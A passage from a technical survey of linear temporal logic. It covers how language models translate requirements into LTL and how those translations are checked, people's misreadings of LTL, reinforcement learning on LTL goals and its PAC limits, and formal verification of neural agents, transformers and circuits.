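| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding causes most of the fall. The 46.2% for the warehouse is suspiciously high, because the best method grounded every proposition correctly in only 13.0% of sentences. The scoring probably explains this, since the results for all steps together nearly match the share of formulas that passed both example traces. A formula that mistakes the bench for an ordinary chair still passes if the robot waits throughout the satisfying trace and does nothing relevant in the violating one. As in specification mining, two traces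 do not rule out many wrong formulas, so the real fall is probably larger.

The grounding methods were also basic: single prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, all now old. The results show that a perfect score on placeholders is weak evidence of good performance on the whole task, but they don't show how well a current model would ground propositions.

### Checks that need no reference answer

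Outside a benchmark, there is no correct formula to compare a translation with, but a program can still check whether the translation is a well-formed formula, whether any trace satisfies it, and whether all the requirements can be true together. *CoT-TL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used the first two checks and then took a majority vote among several translations. Voting removes occasional errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

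*LTLGuard* combines all three checks with small language models that a company can run on its own computers. While the model writes, a grammar blocks symbols that would make the formula malformed. The tool also finds solved examples similar to the new sentence and adds them to the prompt. The table shows how this affected three models on 70 requirements.

| Model | Well-formed, model alone | Well-formed, with grammar control, examples and feedback | Correct, model alone | Correct, with grammar control, examples and feedback |
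|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 97.1% | 68.5% | 78.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 47.1% | 91.4% | 24.2% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 78.5% | 7.1% | 40.0% |

The grammar did little to help Qwen get the meaning right. With the grammar in the prompt and enforced during generation, but without examples, its formulas were correct 50.0% of the time, less often than with no help. Adding examples raised this to 75.7%.

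The consistency check works on several requirements at once. Take "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". *LTLGuard* translated them as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

The solver found that no trace satisfies this formula, which exposes the conflict. Without the third requirement, it would have found no problem, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two.

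Changing the second sentence to "no request shall be granted" led the model to write G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The full formula was again unsatisfiable, this time because it both forbids and demands a request. An engineer who examined the conflicting parts would find the translation error. With two other wordings, one configuration translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". Each formula is satisfiable by itself, so the combined formula is too, and the satisfiability check misses the conflict between the requirements.

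Most mistranslations pass all these checks. F grant is well-formed, satisfiable and consistent with most other requirements, but it is a poor translation of "every request is eventually granted".

### Examples can decide the meaning

*LTLGuard* also used 36 hard sentences from nl2spec, and its best configuration matched the experts' translations for 75.0% of them. But 15 of the 36 had the same structure as a sentence in the collection of examples. Removing the overlapping examples lowered accuracy to 50.0%, or to 63.9% counting five translations that reflected other plausible readings.

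One of the hard sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The reference formula begins with ¬(a ∧ b), which means that at least one of the two is false. Without the matching example, the model wrote ¬a ∧ ¬b, which means both are false. If a is always true and b and c are always false, the reference formula is false but the model's formula is true. Changing the formula stored with the example also changed the model's answer. A company could use this to teach a model its own conventions, but one badly chosen example could cause the same misreading throughout a specification.

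### Comparing formulas by meaning

If a reference formula exists, a solver can check whether the translation is equivalent to it by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. The two are equivalent if there is no such trace. This check detects any difference between the formulas, including those that VLTL-Bench's pairs of traces can miss.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used this test on a much more varied benchmark. They generated 897 random formulas, added 578 rewritten versions and used fixed rules to turn each one into English. Three language models then paraphrased each sentence, for a total of 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. All propositions are placeholders, so the benchmark does not test grounding. The table shows the results when the prompt included a few solved examples.

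| Model | New benchmark | VLTL-Bench templates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 69.1% |

These are the newest results for general language models, though stronger models have since come out. Accuracy fell with longer formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators and larger automata. The length of the English sentence affected accuracy much less.

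The scores understate how well these models would handle ordinary requirements. The random formulas have up to nine levels of temporal operators, which few engineers would write in a requirement. Some errors also came from the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had mistranslated and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten points.

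The second column is puzzling because a small fine-tuned model had scored 100% on VLTL-Bench's placeholder sentences. The benchmark has so few templates that fine-tuning can teach a model its conventions, which a general model has to guess. One convention is whether an "if" rule applies at every step. A VLTL-Bench sentence requires a robot to avoid a gas leak if it has delivered aid and then asked for help. The sentence never says "always", but the reference formula starts with G, so the rule applies at every step. A solved example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt instead translates "if p₁ holds, then from that point on p₂ must always hold" as p₁ → G p₂, without an outer G. A model that follows either convention consistently will fail some items that use the other.

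Bayat and colleagues also tested instructions for a vehicle that moves between coloured regions, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of them correctly. They attribute the lower score to grounding, but the colours are easy to match, so the extra rewriting into robot instructions may have caused part of the drop. Translation failed far more often than the search for a controller. The control software found a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations it supports, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas.

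### Statistical guarantees

Some methods promise a limit on how often translations are wrong. Sundarsingh and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases with known answers so that it will rarely exclude the right answer in new ones. Their program builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time:

- It asks GPT-4o for the next piece ten times and counts how often each answer occurs.
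- It keeps every piece whose share of the answers reaches the threshold.
- If several pieces remain, it asks a second model, DeepSeek V3, in the same way and keeps only the pieces that both models support.
- If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

To set the threshold, the researchers take tasks with known formulas and record, for each one, the lowest share of answers that the correct piece received from either model at any step. With 200 tasks and a target of 95%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of these 200 shares. If it is 0.3, the program keeps every piece that makes up at least 30% of the answers. The program would then have kept the correct pieces at every step in at least 191 of the 200 tasks.

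| Target | Success on similar tasks | Tasks that needed the user | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% |

The shortfalls at 95% and 97% are small enough to be due to chance in ten rounds of 20 test tasks. On a separate sample from the same dataset, GPT-4o's most frequent answer was right 87.4% of the time. The second model mainly reduces the user's workload. Without it, the user would have had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the tasks.

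The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 200 and that the user picks the correct piece whenever it is on the list. The last column shows results when the first assumption fails, with a threshold from delivery tasks applied to instructions about communication, exploration and talking to people. Whoever wrote the reference formulas also decided what counts as correct, so a user who reads the delivery instruction in the second way could get the wrong formula every time, and the guarantee would not cover it.

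Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, leave the translator alone and add a filter that accepts or rejects each finished formula. The filter combines two signs of trouble. One is a mismatch between the original sentence and an English back-translation of the formula, and the other is disagreement among repeated translations. The program accepts as many formulas as it can while keeping

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

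on n sentences with known answers, where α is the permitted risk. With 199 sentences and a risk of 5%, it can accept at most nine wrong formulas.

This limits accepted errors as a share of all sentences. Their share of accepted formulas can be much higher. If the filter accepts formulas for only a fifth of the sentences, a 5% limit allows a quarter of those formulas to be wrong. A good filter has to tell right from wrong translations, which is hard with strong models. When GPT-5.2 translated into Signal Temporal Logic, a relative of LTL for continuous signals, by either sign alone a wrong translation looked more suspicious than a correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

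### What people get wrong

These methods rely on people to write reference formulas, choose between candidates or approve the result. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL. The idea for the study came from a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

They ran four surveys over two years. They used the first, with 90 students, to collect questions that revealed misunderstandings. In the next three, they put such questions to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

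| Group | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when describing a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G, which the benchmarks also treat inconsistently. About half of the 57 students overlooked that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. Others believed that φ must become false when ψ becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) also describes this second misreading.

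A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers from students and people connected with a research symposium on temporal logic over finite traces. It found similar problems among specialists. The symposium group wrote 34% of their formulas incorrectly, while error rates in the student groups ranged from 21% to 66%.

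One question asked for "Red is on exactly once". Fourteen people in the study wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This requires red to be on at some step and never afterward, but it also allows red to be on earlier. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which keeps red off until the one step when it is on. Another question described a green light that may be on for a while and then goes off for good. Two students wrote G green U G ¬green, which reads well in English. But G green requires the light to stay on forever, so the formula is true only if the light is never on. Removing the first G gives the correct formula, green U G ¬green.

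These error rates do not apply directly to engineering work. The researchers chose questions that people had struggled with before, many respondents had no tools to test their formulas, and some at the symposium were short of time. But the questions were also very simple, involving only three lights or three features of a train, and real specifications are harder.

### Reviewing a translation

Many tools don't require users to read LTL. Bayat and colleagues' program translates the formula back into English with fixed rules and has the user confirm the result. Users can catch an error this way only if the English shows how the formula differs from what they meant. The rules translate φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", which doesn't specify whether ψ has to happen or whether φ has to stop, the two points that people misunderstand. A user could therefore approve the sentence even though the formula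 means something else. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors their users catch.

Traces are a better basis for review. In the follow-up study, the symposium group made mistakes in 8% of questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula, compared with 34% when writing formulas. For the least experienced students, the error rates were 27% and 66%. A reviewer's task can be even easier, because the tool can work out which formula accepts the trace and ask only whether that behaviour should be allowed.

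*LTLGuard* describes a tool, LLMon, that works this way. It generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user example traces that satisfy some readings but not others. For the delivery instruction, the user would see a robot that drops off its package before reaching street 4 and would only have to say whether that is acceptable. The method fails if all the candidate formulas share the same mistake, because no trace then distinguishes them.

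## Training agents on goals written in temporal logic

Reactive synthesis builds a system from a formula, but it has to allow for everything the environment might do. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the total reward. Most methods multiply a reward that comes k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more.

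Training an agent on an LTL goal means looking for a policy that maximizes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. A labelling function turns each run into a trace by listing which propositions are true in each state.

### Why the present state is not enough

"Visit A, then B, and never C" is F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c in LTL. Suppose a robot starts on a middle square M, with A on its left, B on its right and C behind it. Compare three short runs:

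- M, A, M, B
- M, A, M, A
- M, B, M, A

Only the first run visits A and then B. But a reward that depends only on the current square cannot rank it above both of the others. The first run ranks above the second only if B has a higher reward than A, because the two runs differ only in their last square. It ranks above the third only if A has a higher reward than B, because those runs differ only in which of the two squares comes first, and discounting gives earlier rewards more weight. Without discounting, the first and third runs always tie.

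The policy has the same problem. The robot should go left the first time it is on M and right the second time, but a policy whose only input is the current square can't distinguish the two visits.

### Adding the automaton's state

The standard remedy is to convert the formula to an automaton and let the agent observe both its surroundings and the automaton's state. Four states are enough for this formula, and the accepting state is "done so far".

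| Automaton state | Robot on A | Robot on B | Robot on C | Robot on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A | Needs B | Needs A | Failed | Needs A |
| Needs B | Needs B | Done so far | Failed | Needs B |
| Done so far | Done so far | Done so far | Failed | Done so far |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The robot's first visit to M is now the pair (M, needs A) and its second is (M, needs B), so the policy can send the robot left in one case and right in the other. The reward can be 1 at every step when the automaton is in its accepting state. The first run then earns a reward on reaching B and at every later step until the robot touches C, while the other two runs earn nothing.

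The combined system of environment and automaton can be very large, but the program never has to build it. It only updates the automaton's state after each step. For some goals the agent needs an extra action, a jump in the automaton. With F G green, for example, an automaton cannot determine from the past when the final stay in green has begun, so the agent jumps to declare that it has. If the agent later leaves green, that attempt fails.

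### Rewriting the formula during the run

An automaton gives an agent memory for one formula, but training a new policy for every formula is slow. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a single policy that takes the formula as part of its input. After every step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to describe what remains to be done. Visiting A turns F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c into F b ∧ G ¬c, and visiting B then leaves G ¬c. Touching C at any point turns the formula into "false".

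The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false". The robot in the example would never get the positive reward, because G ¬c never becomes "true". The training tasks instead use goals that a finite run can complete, such as ¬c U (a ∧ (¬c U b)), which forbids C only until the robot has reached B.

Each training episode used a new random formula. In the main environment, LetterWorld, the agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid that contains 12 letters, each in two places. A graph neural network processed the formula's syntax tree. One baseline received the original formula without progression, so it had to remember its progress. A second, "myopic" baseline received only information about which propositions would help or hurt at the next step. The table shows the average total reward on tasks with things to avoid, including formulas larger than any in training.

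| Method | Same kind as in training | Deeper nesting | More parallel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| No progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

An average of 0.98 means that at least 98% of episodes succeeded, since a failed episode never earns more than 0. Progression clearly helped, though it gave no advantage over the myopic method on more parallel tasks.

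Vaezipoor and colleagues also built an example that requires looking ahead. Two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also has a red square, the other has a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A myopic agent goes to a blue square without considering the next colour, so it succeeds only half the time.

### Following paths through the automaton

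The policy in *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) reads a sequence of steps, each listing what to reach and what to avoid, instead of the formula itself. For the A, B, C goal, the sequence is "reach A, avoid C", then "reach B, avoid C", then "avoid C" forever. The method is unrelated to Hahn and colleagues' code release of the same name.

The agent trains on random sequences, starting with short ones, and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. It also learns to estimate its expected reward for any sequence. Given a new formula, a program builds the automaton and lists the paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state, and the agent follows the path with the highest estimate. If the goal is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and blue lies in front of green, the agent should choose yellow. Because the paths end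 in cycles, the method also covers endless goals such as G F blue ∧ G F green.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three environments. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between coloured circles, and in FlatWorld the coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. GCRL-LTL is an earlier method that learns to reach single propositions and plans a route through the automaton. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over the formulas in each environment.

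| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL also needed fewer steps than GCRL-LTL on most formulas. On one LetterWorld formula, its successful runs took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 25.6 for GCRL-LTL.

### Successors and a harder comparison

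Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that looking ahead is less important than avoiding violations. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current step of the path. It treats "avoid" as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to weigh against the reward, and switches to another subgoal if the current one takes too long. Where the sensors allow it, the method also replaces the colours in the robot's observations with two categories, "reach" and "avoid". As with the marks "this" and "other" in the symbol-invariant transformer, the network then does not have to learn the same behaviour separately for every colour.

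*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, then compared five methods. One of them, RAD-embeddings, encodes a whole finite automaton as a list of numbers. In the "Arm" environment, a simulated robot arm must reach or avoid coloured regions. The table shows success rates on formulas like those in training and, after the arrow, on unfamiliar ones.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Arm |
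|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action's earlier success on deeper formulas need not contradict its collapse here, because those formulas came from the same generator as its training tasks. The trace-generating transformers also lost most of their accuracy on formulas from a different generator. GenZ-LTL has a large lead, but its developers designed the benchmark, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence. The benchmark also has few situations like the locked doors, where a policy given only "reach blue" cannot reliably select the right room. GenZ-LTL should fail in those situations as often as any other myopic method.

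On endless goals, DeepLTL broke a safety requirement in 3% to 37% of episodes, depending on the task, and GenZ-LTL in 0% to 5%.

After DeepLTL, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues continued to work on looking ahead in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026). They describe each step of a path with a short logical formula instead of a list of cases. With four propositions, for example, a ∧ ¬c replaces a list of four combinations. An attention mechanism lets the policy take later steps into account, and they report better results than earlier methods across a wide range of tasks.

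### What no number of samples can guarantee

A developer might want a guarantee that, after a certain number of training steps, the policy is probably close to the best possible one. Theorists call a goal PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can provide this guarantee for whatever shortfall and chance of failure the developer chooses, using a number of samples that does not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

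Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as a ∧ X a. It is impossible for F b, for G ¬c and for the A, B, C goal.

In their example, the starting state has two buttons, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each press of the good button leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Each press of the bad button leads to an inescapable trap with the same probability. Pressing only the good button satisfies the formula F goal with probability 1, however small p is, while pressing only the bad one never satisfies it.

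Suppose p is one in a million and the agent may practise 10,000 presses. About 99% of the time nothing happens, and the agent can only guess. More practice would help with this p, but not with a p a thousand times smaller. To keep the chance of a bad policy below δ, the agent needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 10%, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. There is no upper limit that covers every p.

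A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent must reach the goal within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the good button succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

The theorem shows that no fixed training budget is enough for every environment, though learning may still succeed in a particular one.

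### Ways around the limit

Setting a deadline is the most direct reply, but it changes the goal, because reaching B one step late counts as failure. It can also make formulas long, as with "a holds for 100 steps", which needs 100 terms in plain LTL.

Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp deadline. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that a guarantee is possible whenever an objective is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future hardly affect its value. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but they can favour a less reliable policy. In an example from Jackermeier and Abate, the safe choice visits an accepting state every second step forever. The risky choice has a 99% chance of visiting one at every step forever and a 1% chance of never visiting one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the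 safe choice is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 and the risky one 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9, so training favours the policy that fails 1% of the time.

Eventual discounting corrects this by applying the discount only at visits to accepting states. The safe choice then has the higher return, but a goal reached after a million presses is worth as much as one reached immediately, which brings back the problem with the two buttons. Jackermeier and Abate chose to discount every step in DeepLTL because they also wanted efficient behaviour.

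A third option is to assume something about the environment, such as a lower limit on its non-zero transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee for all LTL goals if the user supplies one additional parameter of this kind. The user may be unable to find the parameter's value in an unknown environment, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the value is wrong.

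Others give up the fixed budget and ask only that the policy become optimal eventually. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, study goals of the form "reach one of these states", to which every LTL goal can be reduced. Their algorithm starts by guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2. After each stage, it halves the guess, the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. Once the guess is low enough, each stage has a valid guarantee. The chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy is optimal. If the smallest transition probability is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20, but the user doesn't know that probability and so can't tell when that stage has come.

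This algorithm has to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids this with a version of Q-learning, which keeps one running estimate for each state-action pair. The estimates converge to the true success probabilities without discounting, provided the agent can't wander forever without reaching either a target or a dead end. The method needs far less memory and, on standard benchmarks, far fewer samples, but it gives no guarantee at any particular stopping time.

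### What a high success rate shows

Jackermeier and Abate ran each trained policy for 500 episodes per formula. If a policy succeeds in all 500, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence about new episodes drawn the same way, with the same formula and simulator, but little evidence about rare layouts that never came up. The drop on unfamiliar formulas also shows how much performance can change with the task.

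The score also depends on the labelling function. If a sensor fails to detect C, a run that touches C counts as a success. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume error-free labels, but outside a simulator someone has to supply them. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses tasks in which the agent has only raw observations.

No finite test can observe success on an endless goal, so *SpecRLBench* reports violations and visits to accepting states instead. Even a low violation rate can be misleading. On one group of ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL broke a safety requirement in 5% of episodes. If runs continued beyond one episode and each stretch of that length carried the same risk, more than half of runs would contain a violation after 14 stretches, and the probability of satisfying G ¬c forever would be zero.

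A proof that a trained policy has a given property must cover every run that the policy and its environment can produce together. Proof methods therefore need a model of the environment, which reinforcement learning does not require.

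## Proving temporal properties of neural networks

Neural networks have two roles in proofs of temporal formulas. A network can be part of the system that has to satisfy the formula, or it can help find a proof about another system, such as a circuit. So far, networks have been far more successful in the second role.

### An agent in a loop with its environment

Whether a formula such as "the pole never falls" is true depends on both the agent and its environment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models the two as a closed loop. At each step, the agent observes part of the environment. From this observation and its memory, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, its network computes an action and a new memory. The environment then moves to its next state. The model can allow several next states for the same action, for example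 to account for wind. A formula is proved only if it is true of every run the model allows.

The atomic propositions are linear inequalities about the environment, such as x ≤ 1 for a cart at position x. The network and the environment must also consist of linear pieces. Many networks do, because they are built from the function max(0, z), called ReLU, which has one linear piece for negative z and another for positive z.

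A bounded formula uses only X and the ordinary logical operators, so it concerns a fixed number of steps. For example, to prove that some quantity is at most 2 at step 3, a program can compute the largest value the quantity can reach at that step and compare it with 2. This computation is a mixed-integer linear program, in which a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU at each step records which of the ReLU's two linear pieces applies. A solver can always settle such a problem in finite time, so bounded formulas are decidable. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations.

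A faster method tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 at each step and updates a memory z, which starts at 0:

- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- new z = max(0, old z + y₁ − y₂)

Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the method allows z to grow by up to 1 per step. Its upper limits for z are 1, 2 and 3, so it can't prove that z ≤ 2 at step 3. z actually stays at 0, because y₂ is always at least as large as y₁. The method misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent.

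Hosseini and colleagues try the fast method first. If it fails, they use the bounds it computed to simplify the exact problem. In the example, x₁ + x₂ has a lower bound of at least zero, so the ReLU in y₂ never changes its input and needs no binary variable.

### Formulas without a time limit

Formulas with G, F or U are undecidable in general for these systems, which, unlike circuits, can have infinitely many states. Three techniques settle some cases:

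- Following the loop for k steps can refute G φ by finding a violation, or prove F φ if φ becomes true within k steps on every run.
- A lasso can refute F φ. If a run returns to an earlier state of both environment and memory before φ has been true, it can repeat that cycle forever.
- An invariant can prove G φ. It is a set of states that contains every starting state, that no step leaves, and in which φ is always true.

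The published lasso algorithm has a gap, because it reports a lasso whenever a state can occur at two different steps, even if no single run visits that state twice. Suppose a system can start in A or B, and always moves from A to B and from B to the goal. B can occur at step 0 and step 1, so the algorithm would reject F goal, although every run reaches the goal. A correct version must require a single run to visit the state twice. The paper's tests of F formulas use a pendulum with an uncertain starting position, so their negative results are reliable only if the software adds this requirement.

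### Sizes and times

The clearest measurements are for a simulated lunar lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to prove is that the lander tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 seconds | 5.8 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 8,649 seconds | 77.7 seconds | 50.4 seconds |
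| 10 | Over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 seconds | 396 seconds |

The paper describes the gain over the 2023 method at longer horizons as about tenfold, but at ten steps the gain is 3.5- to 4-fold for all three angles tested.

Proofs over an unbounded time horizon can be quicker if an invariant is found early. For a network with two layers of 16 units, trained to balance a pole on a cart, each of four proofs took less than 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four attempts timed out after 10,000 seconds.

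The simulators compute motion with trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the replacement applies to the original simulator only if the model accounts for the approximation error.

### Why transformers are hard to verify

Bergsträßer and colleagues write that tools for verifying simpler networks have improved over the last decade, but still mostly cannot verify transformers. They proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. The transformers they studied use hard attention and recognise the same languages as LTL formulas, but the smallest equivalent formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer.

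They also proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether any string satisfies an LTL formula is only PSPACE-complete. Verifying a transformer means checking whether it accepts a string that violates a given formula. This is at least as hard as deciding whether it accepts any string, because every string violates the formula "false".

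The proof relies on counters. Suppose a transformer accepts only strings made of numbered blocks, such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# ... #1111b#

At each #, attention finds the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. If the numbers must start at 0000 and end at 1111, the shortest accepted string has 16 blocks. With n-bit numbers, the shortest accepted string has 2ⁿ blocks, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

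LTL can express a counter like this too, but attention has an advantage when the numbering restarts after the last block, so that each pass forms a row of 2ⁿ cells and the number gives the column. To compare a cell with the one above it, the transformer has to find the most recent block with the same number. This takes one attention step, whereas the obvious LTL formula would have to list all 2ⁿ numbers. If the bits are coded as 1 and −1, the dot product of two numbers is n when they are equal and less when they differ, so matching blocks get the highest score.

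Each row can now represent the memory of a simple machine, and the next row its memory one step later. If the machine counts through every number with 2ⁿ bits, the shortest accepted string is at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols long. An LTL formula that accepts any string accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size, so an equivalent formula must be exponentially large. The rows can also represent any other computation that fits in 2ⁿ cells. An accepted string then exists only if the computation succeeds, which is why the question is so hard.

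The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every transformer of this kind, but it doesn't show that any particular model is hard to verify. Engineers still use LTL model checking, for example, although it is PSPACE-complete. A trained model may contain no large counters, and it is an open question whether training tends to produce compact transformers that do. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters. They also identify an easier type, in which attention covers only earlier positions and always settles ties in favour of the leftmost. For this type, the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

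Limiting the input length also makes the problem easier. The strings in the proof are too long for any real model. Deciding whether the transformer accepts some string of at most L symbols is in NP, because a program can check a proposed string in time polynomial in L. The search can still be far too large in practice when L is in the thousands.

### A network as a proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a neural network can safely do the searching if a solver does the checking. Mirco Giacobbe and three colleagues applied this idea to LTL in *Neural Model Checking*. As in ordinary model checking, a program combines the circuit with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The circuit violates the formula only if some run visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. To rule this out, a network gives every combined state a whole number, its rank, with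 two conditions:

- The rank never rises from one step to the next.
- The rank falls by at least 1 whenever a step leaves an accepting state.

A circuit has finitely many states, so there is a lowest rank and the ranks cannot fall forever. If both conditions hold, every run visits accepting states only finitely often and therefore satisfies the formula. A function that meets these conditions is called a ranking function.

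One example is a controller for a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties completely and starts again. Part of its specification is G F full. A violating run would need a point after which the buffer is never full again. The automaton guesses such a point and then stays in an accepting state for as long as the buffer is not full. The network gives that accepting state these ranks:

| Packets in the buffer | 6, emptying | 3, emptying | 0 | 3, filling | 6, filling | 7, full |
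|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The rank is always 14 before the automaton makes its guess, so making the guess never raises it. After the guess, the rank falls by 1 at every step. Once the buffer is full, the rank would have to jump from 1 back to 14, but the automaton can't continue from there because its guess was wrong.

The program trains the network on randomly generated steps of the combined system until both conditions hold on all of them. It then rounds the network's weights so that the network uses only whole-number arithmetic, and a solver searches for any possible step that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and resumes training. If no such step exists, the network is a valid proof. The solver only has to consider single steps, however long the circuit runs.

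Errors in training therefore cannot lead to a false proof. If the network ranked a filling buffer at 3 when it held five packets and at 4 when it held six, the solver would find that step and reject the network. Rounding can't introduce an undetected error either, because the solver checks the rounded network. A badly trained network leaves the question open, but it isn't evidence that the circuit is faulty. Users still have to trust the solver and the software that translates the circuit and the formula.

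The test set contained 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten standard circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The neural method solved 180. The better of two commercial tools solved 156 and the best academic tool, nuXmv, solved 117. The networks had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. The neural method failed on all ten tasks from one design because training got stuck before the conditions held even on the sampled steps.

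### Adding invariants

The 2024 method requires the ranking conditions to hold in every state, including states the circuit can never reach. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), by the same team of Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, removes this restriction by adding a threshold. The states ranked at or below the threshold form an invariant, and the ranking conditions have to hold only in those states.

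Their example is a circuit that counts up from 0, where a is true below 60 and b is true at exactly 60. The circuit satisfies a U b. As it runs, the rank starts at 61 and falls at every step until b is true. A run that started at 61 would violate the formula immediately, since neither a nor b is true there, but no run starts there and the invariant excludes that case.

The table shows how many of 634 tasks each method solved.

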